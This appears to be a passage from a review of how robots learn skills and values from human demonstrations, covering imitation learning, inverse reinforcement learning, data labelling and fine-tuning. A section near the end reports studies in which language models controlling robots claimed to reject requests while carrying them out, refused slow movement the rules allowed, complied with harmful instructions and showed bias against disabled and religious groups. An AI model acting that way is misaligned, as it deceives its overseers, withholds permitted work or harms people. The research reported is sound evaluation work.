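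This is more encouraging than what Gandhi and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the newer policies have some memory and can represent several possible movements, while most of the older ones predicted a single movement from the current situation. The studies also used different operators and amounts of data. The newer results cover only four people and two simulated tasks. Mixing reduced performance by an extra 9% on Can, with an interval from 1% to 17%. In a smaller test with diffusion policies, mixing again appeared to cause an extra reduction, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

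### Evening out the speed

If differences between operators cause the extra difficulty, engineers could try to remove the harmful ones from the recordings. Shi and colleagues remove differences in speed, which they regard as noise, but keep differences in route.

They rejected two simpler solutions. Making every movement equally fast would remove the slow phases that a task needs, such as lining up a plug with its socket. Stretching every recording of a task to the same length would leave the variation within each recording, and some recordings should be longer because the objects started further away.

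Their solution is an action-rate model, a small network that looks at the camera images and predicts how far the arm usually moves in the next short stretch of time. Training it with squared error makes it predict an average, which is what the researchers want here. They also freeze the part of the network that processes images, so that it can't easily memorise the speed of each recording. If r(o) is the predicted amount of movement for the images o, and v(L) is the amount in the next L steps of a demonstration, the method chooses

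L* = argmin |r(o) − v(L)|, with L between 0.5T and 1.5T,

where T is the number of steps the policy normally predicts. Software then stretches or compresses the chosen piece to T steps.

Suppose one operator moves the coffee pot at ten centimetres a second, another moves it at four, and the model predicts 5.7 centimetres for the next second. The method would stretch 0.57 seconds of the fast recording to one second and compress about 1.43 seconds of the slow one to the same length. Both movements would then cover 5.7 centimetres, each along its operator's own route. If everyone slows down as the pot nears the mug, the model predicts a lower speed there and the slowdown is kept, but if only one careful operator does so, averaging removes most of it.

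The researchers tested the method on a real robot with four tasks: pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table. Evening out the speed in both pre-training (the first, general round of training) and fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1. Doing so only in pre-training raised it to 0.49, and only in fine-tuning to 0.50. Pouring improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. The overall gain matched the gain from using 2.5 times as much pre-training data. It could be larger when data were scarce, as when the sandwich score rose from 0.35 to 0.52 with 15 fine-tuning demonstrations.

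These results are good, but they concern speed, not the number of people. None of the tests compared a small team with a large one, and the method also evens out differences between one person's quick and slow attempts. Shi and colleagues note that the method wouldn't suit a game like ping-pong, where speed is part of the skill, and that it leaves meaningless pauses in the data. It also needs a robot that can follow the altered movements precisely.

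Shi's group may worry too little about differences in route. In the egg experiment, people disagreed about which way to tilt the pan, and evening out their speed would not have changed that. Guo and colleagues also cite a study by Luo and colleagues that measured how much the shapes of demonstrated movements varied, ignoring speed. Success often rose at first as the movements became more varied, then fell. A policy may need plenty of examples of each route before having more routes helps.

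Better equipment can reduce some differences before recording begins. In *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026), 12 people steered a robot finger to press one of two neighbouring buttons that they couldn't see. Without touch feedback at the fingertip, they developed their own strategies, such as pressing at different points until the right button went down. A display with 32 tiny inflatable domes let them feel where the robot's finger was touching something, which made their movements more alike from one attempt to the next and from person to person.

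A π0.5 policy fine-tuned on demonstrations with this feedback succeeded more often and worked faster than one fine-tuned on demonstrations without it. The feedback also reduced unnecessary movement, so greater consistency may explain only part of the improvement.

### One demonstration or a hundred tasks

The most extreme form of consistency is a single demonstration. *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts one successful demonstration to new arrangements of the same objects. A language model first divides the demonstration into stages, each tied to an object. The system then uses reinforcement learning to determine when each stage should end and how to shift its path. With these adapted stages, it generates a set of successful demonstrations for behaviour cloning.

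On nine simulated tasks for two-armed robots, policies trained on the generated data succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 76.3% for the same amount of data from an earlier generation method. One teacher may therefore be enough to make a robot very capable at a task, though the tests changed only the positions of the objects, not their shapes or the task itself. The robot would probably also take on that teacher's grip, because the system replays the gripper and finger commands unchanged. If the teacher had an odd way of closing the hand, every generated demonstration would contain it.

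The best reply from supporters of breadth is that a household robot has to cope with much more than a mug in a new position. Amirian and colleagues report that in BC-Z, a 2021 project, pooling data from several robots and operators also made a single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame the problem. After training on more than 100 tasks, the robot succeeded 44% of the time on 24 tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

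This matters because robomimic's developers, Gandhi's group and Guo's group all trained policies on one task at a time. If twenty people each pour in their own way, a policy that learns only to pour gets twenty versions of the same task, while one that also learns to wipe, stack and fold can use all of its data to learn what those tasks have in common, such as how to approach an object. This is a plausible explanation for the BC-Z result, but still a guess. Training on many tasks also may not completely remove the problems caused by differences between teachers. Shi and colleagues pre-trained on data from a collection of 217 tasks and still gained a little from evening out the speed at that stage.

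Larger collections support breadth in places more clearly than breadth in people. Amirian and colleagues review several of them:

- Adding DROID, which 50 people recorded, to a robot's training data raised success by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and 17 in unfamiliar ones, compared with the next best option. An equally large part of DROID with fewer scenes did worse in unfamiliar conditions.
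- The developers of π0.5 increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data fixed. Performance in new homes generally improved.
- Lin and colleagues (2025) found that about 50 demonstrations for each combination of place and object were enough, and that further ones brought little. Policies trained in 32 places succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places.

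OpenVLA, by contrast, did better without DROID, so a collection that helps one model can evidently hurt another.

Results for loosely scripted video of people are also mixed. Amirian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kareer and colleagues in which human video nearly doubled a robot's performance in settings that appeared only in that video, in one case raising it from 32% to 71%. The gain appeared only after the model had trained on enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. In another 2026 study, Long and colleagues kept the amount of video fixed at 200,000 clips and found no consistent benefit from more varied scenes, objects or interactions alone. Variety seems to help most when a model has already trained on a broad range of data.

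### Selecting and weighting demonstrations

A company could also record a wide range of people and decide afterwards which demonstrations to use. Guo and colleagues describe several methods for this. DemInf favours demonstrations that strengthen the statistical link between situations and actions. CUPID estimates how much each demonstration affects the robot's success. Some other methods filter for smooth movement, and others estimate each operator's expertise during training and give more weight to the more skilled ones. ReMix chooses weights for whole datasets.

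Selection can matter even for a very large collection. In a study by Long and colleagues, which Amirian and colleagues also describe, training on unfiltered first-person video made a robot slightly worse than training on robot data alone. When the researchers kept only clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, 975 of the 3,976 hours, the video became slightly helpful. The differences were only one or two percentage points.

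A selection method that rewards predictable movements may discard unusual techniques along with mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues' score would penalise a sideways tilt of the pan in a familiar situation, even if the tilt got the egg onto the plate every time. CUPID is less prone to this problem because it uses results, but a technique that appears in only one or two recordings may have too little effect to detect.

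### Separating people from places

Amirian and colleagues point out that no controlled study has yet varied the number of people while keeping the hours of first-person video fixed. They suggest their dataset could allow such a study, because each recording carries an anonymous code for the person who made it. The first release contains 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people doing their normal work. The median person contributed 21.3 minutes, and the most prolific contributed 22.3 hours. Twenty hours of video could therefore come from one person or from about 56 people who each contributed the median amount.

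However, that comparison couldn't show whether any improvement came from the extra people or the extra places, because people recorded in their own homes and workplaces. A group of 56 people would also bring roughly 56 kitchens, workshops or building sites, and usually different jobs. The researchers could match the groups by type of work and setting, but each person would still record in a different place. A cleaner experiment would have everyone record in the same set of kitchens. The researchers could then train one policy on a single person's recordings from every kitchen and another on the same number of hours divided among the whole group.

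## Whether value judgements pass through demonstrations

A robot that finishes its tasks reliably may still not share its teachers' priorities. If it copies a teacher well, it will act in line with the teacher's values in the situations the teacher demonstrated. Robots copy tempo and movement well enough to make this plausible. To hold those values, a robot would also have to apply them in situations that nobody demonstrated. There seems to be no experiment in which a robot did this with one operator's values. Many of a trained robot's judgements also come from other people or from the text a language model was trained on.

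### Knives in two kitchens

Suppose a worker records herself unloading a dishwasher and always puts the knives away first. She may do this because a blade left on the counter could cut someone, or because the knife drawer is the nearest one. Both reasons lead to the same movements in this kitchen, so a researcher who at first thinks they are equally likely should still think so after watching 100 recordings.

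In the next kitchen, the knife drawer is across the room and the spoon drawer is beside the dishwasher. A worker who worries about cuts would still put the knives away first, while one who wants to save steps would start with the spoons. If people act on their reasons nine times in ten, and the two reasons seem equally likely at first, one recording of a worker starting with the knives raises the odds to 9 to 1 that the reason is caution rather than saving steps. A second such recording raises them to 81 to 1.

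A robot trained by behaviour cloning may have learned neither reason. It may have linked the look of a knife with going first, and it would then pass for a cautious worker in the second kitchen. Other changes would expose the difference:

| Situation | Worker who worries about cuts | Worker who saves steps | Robot that links knives with going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kitchen | Knives first | Knives first | Knives first |
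| Knife drawer across the room | Knives first | Spoons first | Knives first |
| Same, but the knives are blunt plastic | No reason to start with the knives | Spoons first | Probably knives first |
| Same, but with scissors instead of knives | Scissors first | Spoons first | Hard to predict |

In a café where the counter and tools never change, the owner might never notice which of these the robot had learned, but a household robot will eventually come across scissors.

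### Inferring what the teacher wants

Inverse reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, tries to find the teacher's reason for acting. It starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A robot with the right reward could work out for itself what to do about scissors.

One common version assumes that people choose a course of action τ with a probability that grows with its total reward:

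P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)).

If starting with the knives is worth two points more than starting with the spoons, the worker should start with the knives e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, or in about 88% of recordings. The method infers the two-point difference from the 88%. It treats every departure from the best action as random noise, but people also repeat the same mistakes. If a worker always forgets to wipe the counter, the method would wrongly infer that the worker prefers it wet.

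Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They describe a person by a reward R and a "planner" p, which covers everything between wanting and acting, including biases and mistakes. The person's observed policy is π = p(R). Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation cannot recover R, because for any reward at all there is some planner that turns it into the same behaviour. Three extreme explanations always fit:

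- The worker wants nothing, and her planner produces these movements whatever the reward.
- She wants to make exactly these movements for their own sake. The reward is 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other action.
- She hates each of these movements and always chooses the action she likes least.

All three predict the same conduct in every kitchen, so more recordings would not help. A robot that pursues the wrong reward could also do a lot of harm. Its regret is the gap between the score it gets under the person's true reward and the best score it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy π the robot follows,

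max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R).

The maximum on the left is over all rewards R, and the one on the right is over all rewards and all policies π′. So without further assumptions, no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

When explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the worker's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three extreme explanations add only a few lines to such a description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

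A sensible explanation also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), which flips both the planner and the reward. In the reversed version, the worker wants people to cut themselves but plans so badly that she keeps preventing it. A preference for simplicity does not rule this out, because the two explanations are nearly the same length.

The results about simplicity hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. But it is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the extreme ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that human biases are intricate and that people often disagree about what is rational. Even if the conjecture were false, the mirror image would remain a problem.

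### Assumptions, new situations and questions

People infer each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which do not come from observation alone. An engineer could give a robot similar assumptions, for example that people dislike getting cut, or that they usually manage to do what they want in easy, familiar tasks. Either assumption would rule out the explanation that the worker is trying to cause injuries. Some researchers have also modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, while inferring the person's preferences.

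This is a good practical answer, but it means part of the inferred value comes from the engineer. If the engineer assumes that operators are efficient, a slow pour looks like a sign that the operator cares about keeping the counter dry. If the engineer assumes that operators are still learning the controls, it looks like a mistake, and the robot should pour faster.

Another answer is to record the worker in more varied situations. With enough variety, this would work if she were perfectly rational. Only the scale of the reward would remain uncertain, and that does not affect what anyone should do. Recording her in the second kitchen therefore resolves the knife question if we assume that she acts sensibly. That assumption is safe for putting away cutlery, but much less safe for a nurse judging how long a frail patient can wait, because a strange choice there could reflect either an unusual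 priority or an error.

The engineer could also ask the worker for her reasons. In the knife example, "someone could get hurt" would probably be enough. Formally, though, an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and using it requires assuming that people know their own reasons and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people overlooked their own biases. An employee may also give the reason she thinks her employer wants to hear. Asking the worker and then watching her in a second kitchen would be better than either alone.

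None of this helps a robot whose training leaves the answer out. Someone would have to add the reason to the recordings, perhaps in the written instruction, and then check that the policy uses it.

### Generosity in a cooking game

The best evidence that a program can learn a value from behaviour and apply it elsewhere comes from Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online game in which two chefs make onion soup. The participant's onions were closer to the stove than the other chef's. Participants could leave an onion on a shared counter for the other chef, but this took time they could have used to earn points. They did not know that a computer controlled the other chef.

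In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The gap was only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from each group's play. The Latino group's reward put a higher value on an onion being on the shared counter and on the other chef having one than the White group's did.

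This difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers also used the rewards in a different problem, in which a program with some money had to decide at each step whether to keep it or give one unit to a poorer program. The program with the Latino group's reward gave more often.

For the programs to apply what they had learned about onions to money, the researchers had to specify by hand that both were resources and add a penalty for running out. The researchers did not check whether the participants themselves would have given money in the way the programs predicted, so it is uncertain whether the programs had learned the participants' generosity or only something about onions.

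The players' motives for sharing are uncertain too. The other chef called for help whenever it walked past the shared counter empty-handed, and some players may have shared an onion to stop the calls. Oliveira and colleagues measured what people did, not what they believed or intended. Generosity also changed quickly. Participants who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first, so even a perfect learning method would have learned a different value from recordings made a few minutes later.

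The study concerns group averages in a simple game, not one operator and a robot arm. Inverse reinforcement learning gave the researchers a separate reward that they could move to another task. Cloning would not have produced that reward, though it could have reproduced each group's average sharing in the original kitchen.

### Instruction sheets and rejected videos

Commercial operators often have little chance to express their own priorities. At Objectways, a data-labelling company in the Indian town of Karur, towel folders follow a fixed list of hand movements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human*. Naveen Kumar, one of the folders, has to take each towel from a basket on his right using only his right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he misses a step or takes more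 than a minute, he has to start again.

The list specifies which hand to use, the order of steps and where the towel goes. The time limit also favours speed over extra neatness, though its purpose may only be to keep the videos uniform. Kumar might fold more slowly and carefully at home, but nobody could learn that from these videos.

Checking removes more of the workers' own choices. Kumar said that the team sometimes has to delete 150 or 200 videos because of mistakes in folding or placing. By comparison, one delivery to a client in the United States contained 200 videos. If p(a | s) describes what the workers do, the data that survive checking follow

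p(a | s, kept) ∝ p(kept | s, a) × p(a | s).

Suppose 30% of attempts come from people who fold carefully and 70% from people who fold quickly, and the dataset keeps only attempts that meet a time limit. If 20% of the careful attempts and 90% of the quick ones meet it, careful folding makes up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%, of the dataset. A robot trained on it would learn to fold quickly, even though 30% of the attempts were careful.

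Labels can add further judgements. Kumar's team draws boxes around parts of each video, records which way the arm moved and classifies the gestures. Most of this is description, but the company has also annotated 15,000 videos of robots sorting and folding laundry, and anyone who labels these attempts good or bad must decide how crooked a fold must be to count as a failure. A policy that learns from those labels also learns the labeller's standard, just as it learns the standard of whoever wrote the reward during later practice.

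Clients can control the recording in great detail. Dev Mandal, who started a company in Bengaluru to sell movement data, told the Los Angeles Times that clients specified everything down to the colour of the table. A client that can specify this kind of technical detail can also specify how gently to put down a plate.

### What the language model brings

A vision-language-action model may have learned from internet text and images associations about danger, or about kinds of people, that no operator intended. Most experiments test language models that plan for a robot or give it commands, not policies that move the arm directly. These experiments are therefore better evidence about the judgements in language models than about how much those judgements persist after training on demonstrations.

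Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested for discrimination with short prompts about robot tasks. They followed a method in which the robot receives an instruction i and chooses the action l that the language model considers the most probable continuation:

l* = argmax p(l | i).

In one prompt, the robot needed help with a heavy box and had to choose between two people. The researchers varied the descriptions of the people and swapped their order to cancel out any preference for whoever came first. GPT-3.5's probability of choosing a nondisabled person was on average 0.98 higher than its probability of choosing a disabled person. For cooking dinner, the gap was 0.67. The model's preference hardly depended on whether the disability affected the task, so it would pass over a deaf person for carrying a box.

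Mistral 7B, a smaller model, leaned the other way, by 0.33 for the box and 0.35 for dinner. Different models can evidently acquire different biases from text, so a company's choice of model matters. Mistral also had serious biases, choosing an expression of disgust for a robot that meets a Muslim, Jewish, Christian or Iraqi person. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" but not for a Romani person, though both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "gypsy" a slur.

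The researchers also gave four chatbots 31 harmful tasks and asked whether each was acceptable. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and CoPilot one. All four accepted a task that involved taking a mobility aid from its user. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. Each chatbot answered each version of the prompt only once, no robot carried out any of the tasks, and the chatbots date from December 2023, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

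Newer work suggests that social bias persists. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone in five models that take both images and text. On their scale, where 0 means no bias, the least biased model scored 98. The answers also depended on how the question was phrased, so using a single prompt per task, as in the robot study, can mislead. The researchers did not connect the models to robots. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) examines systems that control robot arms and warns that they can inherit and amplify the visual biases of such models, but it does not test for bias against groups of people.

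Developers also add judgements about safety on purpose. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google gave its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about physical scenes, extra training on questions and answers about physical safety. Some of the scenarios come from real injury reports. This training can teach a model that a situation is dangerous even if no operator has demonstrated what to do about it.

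*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a related method in which a model looks at undesirable situations and writes general rules to prevent them. Software then amends the rules so that they agree more closely with the benchmark's answers. The people who decide which situations are undesirable and which answers are right have far more influence over these rules than someone who records a demonstration of a robot pouring coffee. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) extends the tests to video and draws on international safety standards for industrial robots, so at least some of the judgements come from outside the company.

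Tests show that such judgements are not yet dependable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 language models with 270 harmful instructions, based on the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, for a simulated care robot. On average, the models complied with 54.4% of the instructions. The paper suggests that models may refuse less often when controlling a robot because they have to answer in a fixed command format instead of ordinary sentences.

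*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) examined how four language models controlled a humanoid's movement near people. It used 40 sessions of 100 requests each, with text prompts and artificial sensor readings for the main results. The models handled the same kind of request in very different ways:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash usually allowed the movement at a reduced speed. In one case it correctly held the robot to 30% despite a prompt that pushed for more.
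- Claude's most common fault was to refuse altogether when the rules allowed slow movement.
- GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that it had rejected a request while sending the robot off at the requested speed.

Slowing down balances caution and usefulness differently than refusing does, and this difference came from the choice of model, not from any demonstration. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour also shows why a robot's statements about its values are poor evidence of them.

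The most recent study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), directly compares what models say about unsafe tasks with what they do. It tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In text, the researchers asked for step-by-step instructions, or told the model that it controlled a robot and asked for its plan. They then had the models control a simulated robot, with five trials for each combination of model, task and type of command, and tested six of the models on a real two-armed robot. The paper concludes that refusal "does not survive robot control".

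That result also gives reason to doubt that robots pick up their operators' values. These models had extensive training to refuse harmful requests, but their refusals did not carry over from conversation to movement. A few hundred recordings of a careful worker seem less likely than that training to produce a concern for safety that holds up in unfamiliar situations, although nobody has compared the two methods directly.

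### Rolling through stop signs

Human driving habits can conflict with explicit rules. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, while most US states require a full stop, according to The Drive. A car that closely copied ordinary drivers would regularly break the law.

In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, that could drive through all-way stops without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, says that a car could do this at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The driver had to have enabled the function, the car had to detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, and visibility had to be good. Every road into the intersection also needed a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

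The regulator met Tesla twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided on what it called a voluntary recall of 53,822 cars to disable the "rolling stop" function with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla promised that later versions would also leave the function out.

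The filing describes the rolling stop as a function that Tesla designed, with a list of conditions. Someone at the company had judged that saving a few seconds was worth breaking the rule when the risk seemed low. Observers who saw only the car's behaviour could easily have concluded that it had picked up the habit from human drivers.

Disabling that function did not end the problem. Fortune (2023) reported another recall, of 362,758 cars, in February 2023 under pressure from the regulator. Incomplete stops were again among the faults.

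Tesla then moved towards software that learned from drivers. *Cars that learn from humans*, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, says that the new system had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Isaacson that the company used data from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

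*Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (Tesla North, 2023), a fan site's summary of the same account, contrasts this approach with the earlier rule-based system. The two recalls therefore show what regulators demanded of the older software, not what a car absorbs from its examples.

Musk's standard is a value judgement. Passengers reward a smooth, prompt ride, and few would take away a star for a gentle rolling stop on an empty street. A grader who applied the standard faithfully might keep many clips of driving that a traffic court would penalize.

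Strict grading would be difficult too. Suppose only one driver in 20 stops fully, so 10,000 clips contain 500 legal stops and 9,500 rolling ones. If graders keep all the legal stops but wrongly approve 5% of the others, the dataset will contain 500 legal stops and 475 rolling ones. A policy that matched this dataset would roll through nearly half the time.

More recent reporting suggests that choosing good examples has not stopped the cars from breaking traffic laws. Carrier Management (2026) describes hundreds of Tesla workers in Utah who label good and bad driving. It draws on interviews with nine former labellers and a former engineer. The clips that labellers reviewed often showed cars speeding. The cars may have copied this from human drivers, but engineers may also have allowed it or failed to prevent it. The rolling stop is a good reason not to assume that the cars learned to speed.

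### What would count as evidence

To show that an operator's own values had reached a robot, researchers would need to know those values before training. They could interview operators and observe their choices in other tasks. Each operator would then unload dishwashers without an instruction sheet, and the researchers would train a separate policy on each person's recordings. Every policy should start from the same weights, and the researchers shouldn't discard recordings because of the order in which an operator put things away.

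An operator's values can reach a robot trained to imitate recorded demonstrations only if they affect what the operator does on camera, so the recordings would have to come from several kitchens. If everyone worked only in kitchens where the knife drawer was nearest, cautious and convenience-minded operators might give identical demonstrations, and their robots could differ only by chance.

The test should then use objects that appear in none of the recordings, such as scissors or a broken glass, and put the drawers in new places. The operators should face the same situations, so that researchers can compare each robot with its own teacher. With five cautious operators and five who favour convenience, a robot that chose at random would match its teacher half the time. If all ten robots chose at random, the probability that at least nine would match their teachers is 11/1,024, or about 1%.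 As in a test of habits, the researchers would need to train several policies per operator.

Even if the robots succeeded, the language model may already have learned that knives, scissors and broken glass can all cut people, in which case the demonstrations would only have taught the robots to give that danger priority. Training a second set of policies without the internet data would help separate the two contributions. If only the robots trained with that data put the scissors away first, they would have learned the priority from the operator and the idea of a sharp object from the internet.

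No robot experiment of this kind appears to exist. The game study by Oliveira and colleagues comes closest, but it used groups instead of individuals and did not compare the programs' donations with those of the people they learned from.

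## Fitting a robot to one workplace

A café that buys a robot wants it to learn where the clean mugs go without forgetting how to pick one up. The evidence so far favours fine-tuning a policy, already trained on a broad pool of data, on a modest number of local demonstrations. Of the alternatives, training on local demonstrations alone needs the most local data, and telling the robot in words what to do differently needs the least.

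### Local demonstrations, alone or mixed with a pool

A workplace can train a policy entirely on its own staff's demonstrations, so that the policy picks up no outsider's habits. This may be enough for a single task, since ACT can perform well after 50 demonstrations. But the staff have to demonstrate everything, including skills that robots elsewhere already have, such as closing a gripper on a handle. The robot also tends to fail when conditions change, and if only three people recorded its data, each person's habits may be obvious in its behavior.

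Mixing local and pooled demonstrations in one training run spreads that influence. The engineer minimises a weighted sum,

L = w × L_local + (1 − w) × L_pool,

where each L is the policy's average error on one source and w is the weight given to the workplace. In a pool of a million recordings, 500 local ones would make up only 0.05%, and the local customs would probably vanish. With w at 0.2, the software draws each local recording 500 times as often as each pooled one, so the policy may memorise those recordings instead of learning what they have in common. It also needs some clue to which workplace it is in, such as a label or the look of the room, or it may apply the café's customs everywhere.

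The larger obstacle is computing power. When Shi and colleagues pre-trained their model on all of AgiBot's data, they used about three billion training examples, counting repeats. Fine-tuning it took about 20 million, or 150 times fewer. Few cafés would pay for pre-training on that scale. A cheaper compromise is to fine-tune the finished policy on local data mixed with a small sample of general data.

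### Why a broad base helps

Shi and colleagues' comparison of three pre-training sets suggests that a workplace fine-tuning a policy is not better off with a base trained on tasks like its own. Each set contained about 100,000 recordings, a tenth of AgiBot's data. The tests used the same four household tasks as the group's experiments on speed.

The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the same data for the four tasks. Each model made ten attempts per task in a familiar setting, ten with visual distractions and ten with new objects and surroundings. The researchers scored each action 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores.

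| Pre-training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None from robots | 0.28 |
| A tenth, from few scenes | 0.33 |
| A tenth, from the closest tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth, sampled from every task | 0.46 |
| All of it | 0.58 |

The random sample worked better even though only 59.2% of its recordings included a skill the tests required, such as pouring or folding, compared with 71.1% for the closest tasks. It also worked better in the familiar setting, so its advantage wasn't limited to unfamiliar ones. This is probably because the closest tasks mostly repeated what fine-tuning was going to teach, while the random sample supplied knowledge that the local data lacked. The model with no robot pre-training, which was the most similar in the experiment to a robot trained on local data alone, came last.

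Small amounts of local data still improve a robot's performance substantially. In the curves Shi's group fitted, doubling the pre-training data reduces the remaining gap to a perfect score by about 5%, while doubling the fine-tuning demonstrations reduces it by about 37% for wiping a table and 22% for making a sandwich. A workplace can go from 60 to 120 demonstrations in a few days, whereas doubling AgiBot's collection would take another million recordings.

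The experiment didn't test whether broad data would beat an equally large collection from the workplace itself. The training tasks closest to the tests came from AgiBot's own collection, so they didn't share the tests' exact tables, objects or staff. The researchers also drew each sample only once. The scores measure whether the robot did each step, not whether starting with broad data makes it easier or harder to learn a particular team's way of working.

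### Learning a preference or memorising examples

*LIBERO-PeRM*, the simulated benchmark of household preferences by Li and colleagues, does measure the manner of working. It has 312 tasks, each pairing a job in a particular layout with one preference or none, and about 40,800 recorded runs. Besides the success rate, the researchers calculate a preference score,

SA = (1/N) Σ success_n × d_n.

N is the number of attempts, success_n is 1 if attempt n completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and d_n is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 depending on how well the robot followed the preference. Suppose eight of ten attempts succeed, and of those eight, the robot follows the preference fully in four, mostly (¾) in two and not at all in two. The success rate is then 80% and the preference score is 55%.

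Without further training, π0.5, the strongest of six models, completed 97.6% of the tasks that had no preference. When a preference concerned how to carry out a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle, π0.5 completed every task but largely did it the usual way, scoring only 25% for the preference. When the robot had to use a user profile to choose an object or place, task completion and the preference score both fell to 19%.

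Fine-tuning raised the overall preference score from 38% to 82%. The robot may have learned what "by the handle" means, or it may only have memorised how to act in each training scene. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the task and preference the same and changed the layout. The success rate fell from 85% to 37%, and the preference score fell to 28%.

Much of that drop came from robots failing the task. Among successful attempts, the average d (the preference score divided by the success rate) fell from 0.97 to 0.76. For preferences about how to carry out a step, it was still 0.94, but for user profiles it fell from 0.98 to 0.61. So a robot that picked up the mug in a new kitchen would usually still take it by the handle, but it would be much less reliable at choosing the household's preferred drawer.

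Spreading about 2,250 demonstrations over five layouts worked better than dividing the same number between two. Adding recordings of the same layouts with no preference also helped. If every recording at one table shows the robot moving slowly, the data don't show whether the slowness goes with the request or with the table. Recordings at normal speed at the same table show that it goes with the request.

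In the hardest test, the researchers trained a robot on preference A alone and on A and B together, then asked it to follow B alone. If the robot had learned B as a separate idea, it should have been able to do this. It completed 37.5% of the tasks but scored zero for following the preference. Its preference score was somewhat better, at 25%, when it had to combine two preferences it had learned separately.

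These results come from simulation, mostly with generated demonstrations. A real team's recordings would be messier, which could make memorising harder but would also make the preference harder to find. Either way, a workplace should test a fine-tuned robot at a table where nobody recorded demonstrations.

### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning scores the policy only on the new data, so a change in the weights can improve the score while ruining an ability that the new data never exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues measured it by training π0.5 in three ways, with these results:

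| Fine-tuning data | Success with no preference | Preference score | Preference score when only the context implies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tasks only | Not reported | 82% | 43% |
| Ordinary tasks, then preference tasks | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| Both kinds mixed | 91% | 84% | 70% |

The last column uses requests such as "The mug just came out of the microwave", which imply that the robot should use the handle. A robot trained on the two kinds of task in sequence failed nearly half of the ordinary jobs. Some of those failures may have come from applying preferences that nobody had requested. Mixing the two kinds of task avoided most of the damage, but the score on preferences about motion, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove, was 66%, compared with 85% after training on preference tasks only. Each figure comes from one trained model, so another training run might give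 a somewhat different result.

Other studies have measured how robot training affects the visual knowledge that a robot's model learned from the internet. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case. After training on robot movements alone, the model Qwen3-VL fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in a picture. Guessing should score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about images did not prevent the loss.

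*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that OpenVLA lost less, but in nearly every category it still did substantially worse than the model it was built on. The largest drops were in recognising traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols. It could still recognise colours, probably because robot datasets involve them all the time. A workplace that marks its bins with symbols may therefore have more trouble than one that uses coloured lids.

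A robot can fail a quiz about pictures and still fold towels, so these figures don't directly measure lost skill. However, *MAPS* (2025) reviews several studies that link this kind of damage to failures with new tasks, surroundings and wording. A common remedy is to freeze part of the model, usually the part that processes images. Shi's group froze the whole vision-language part during fine-tuning.

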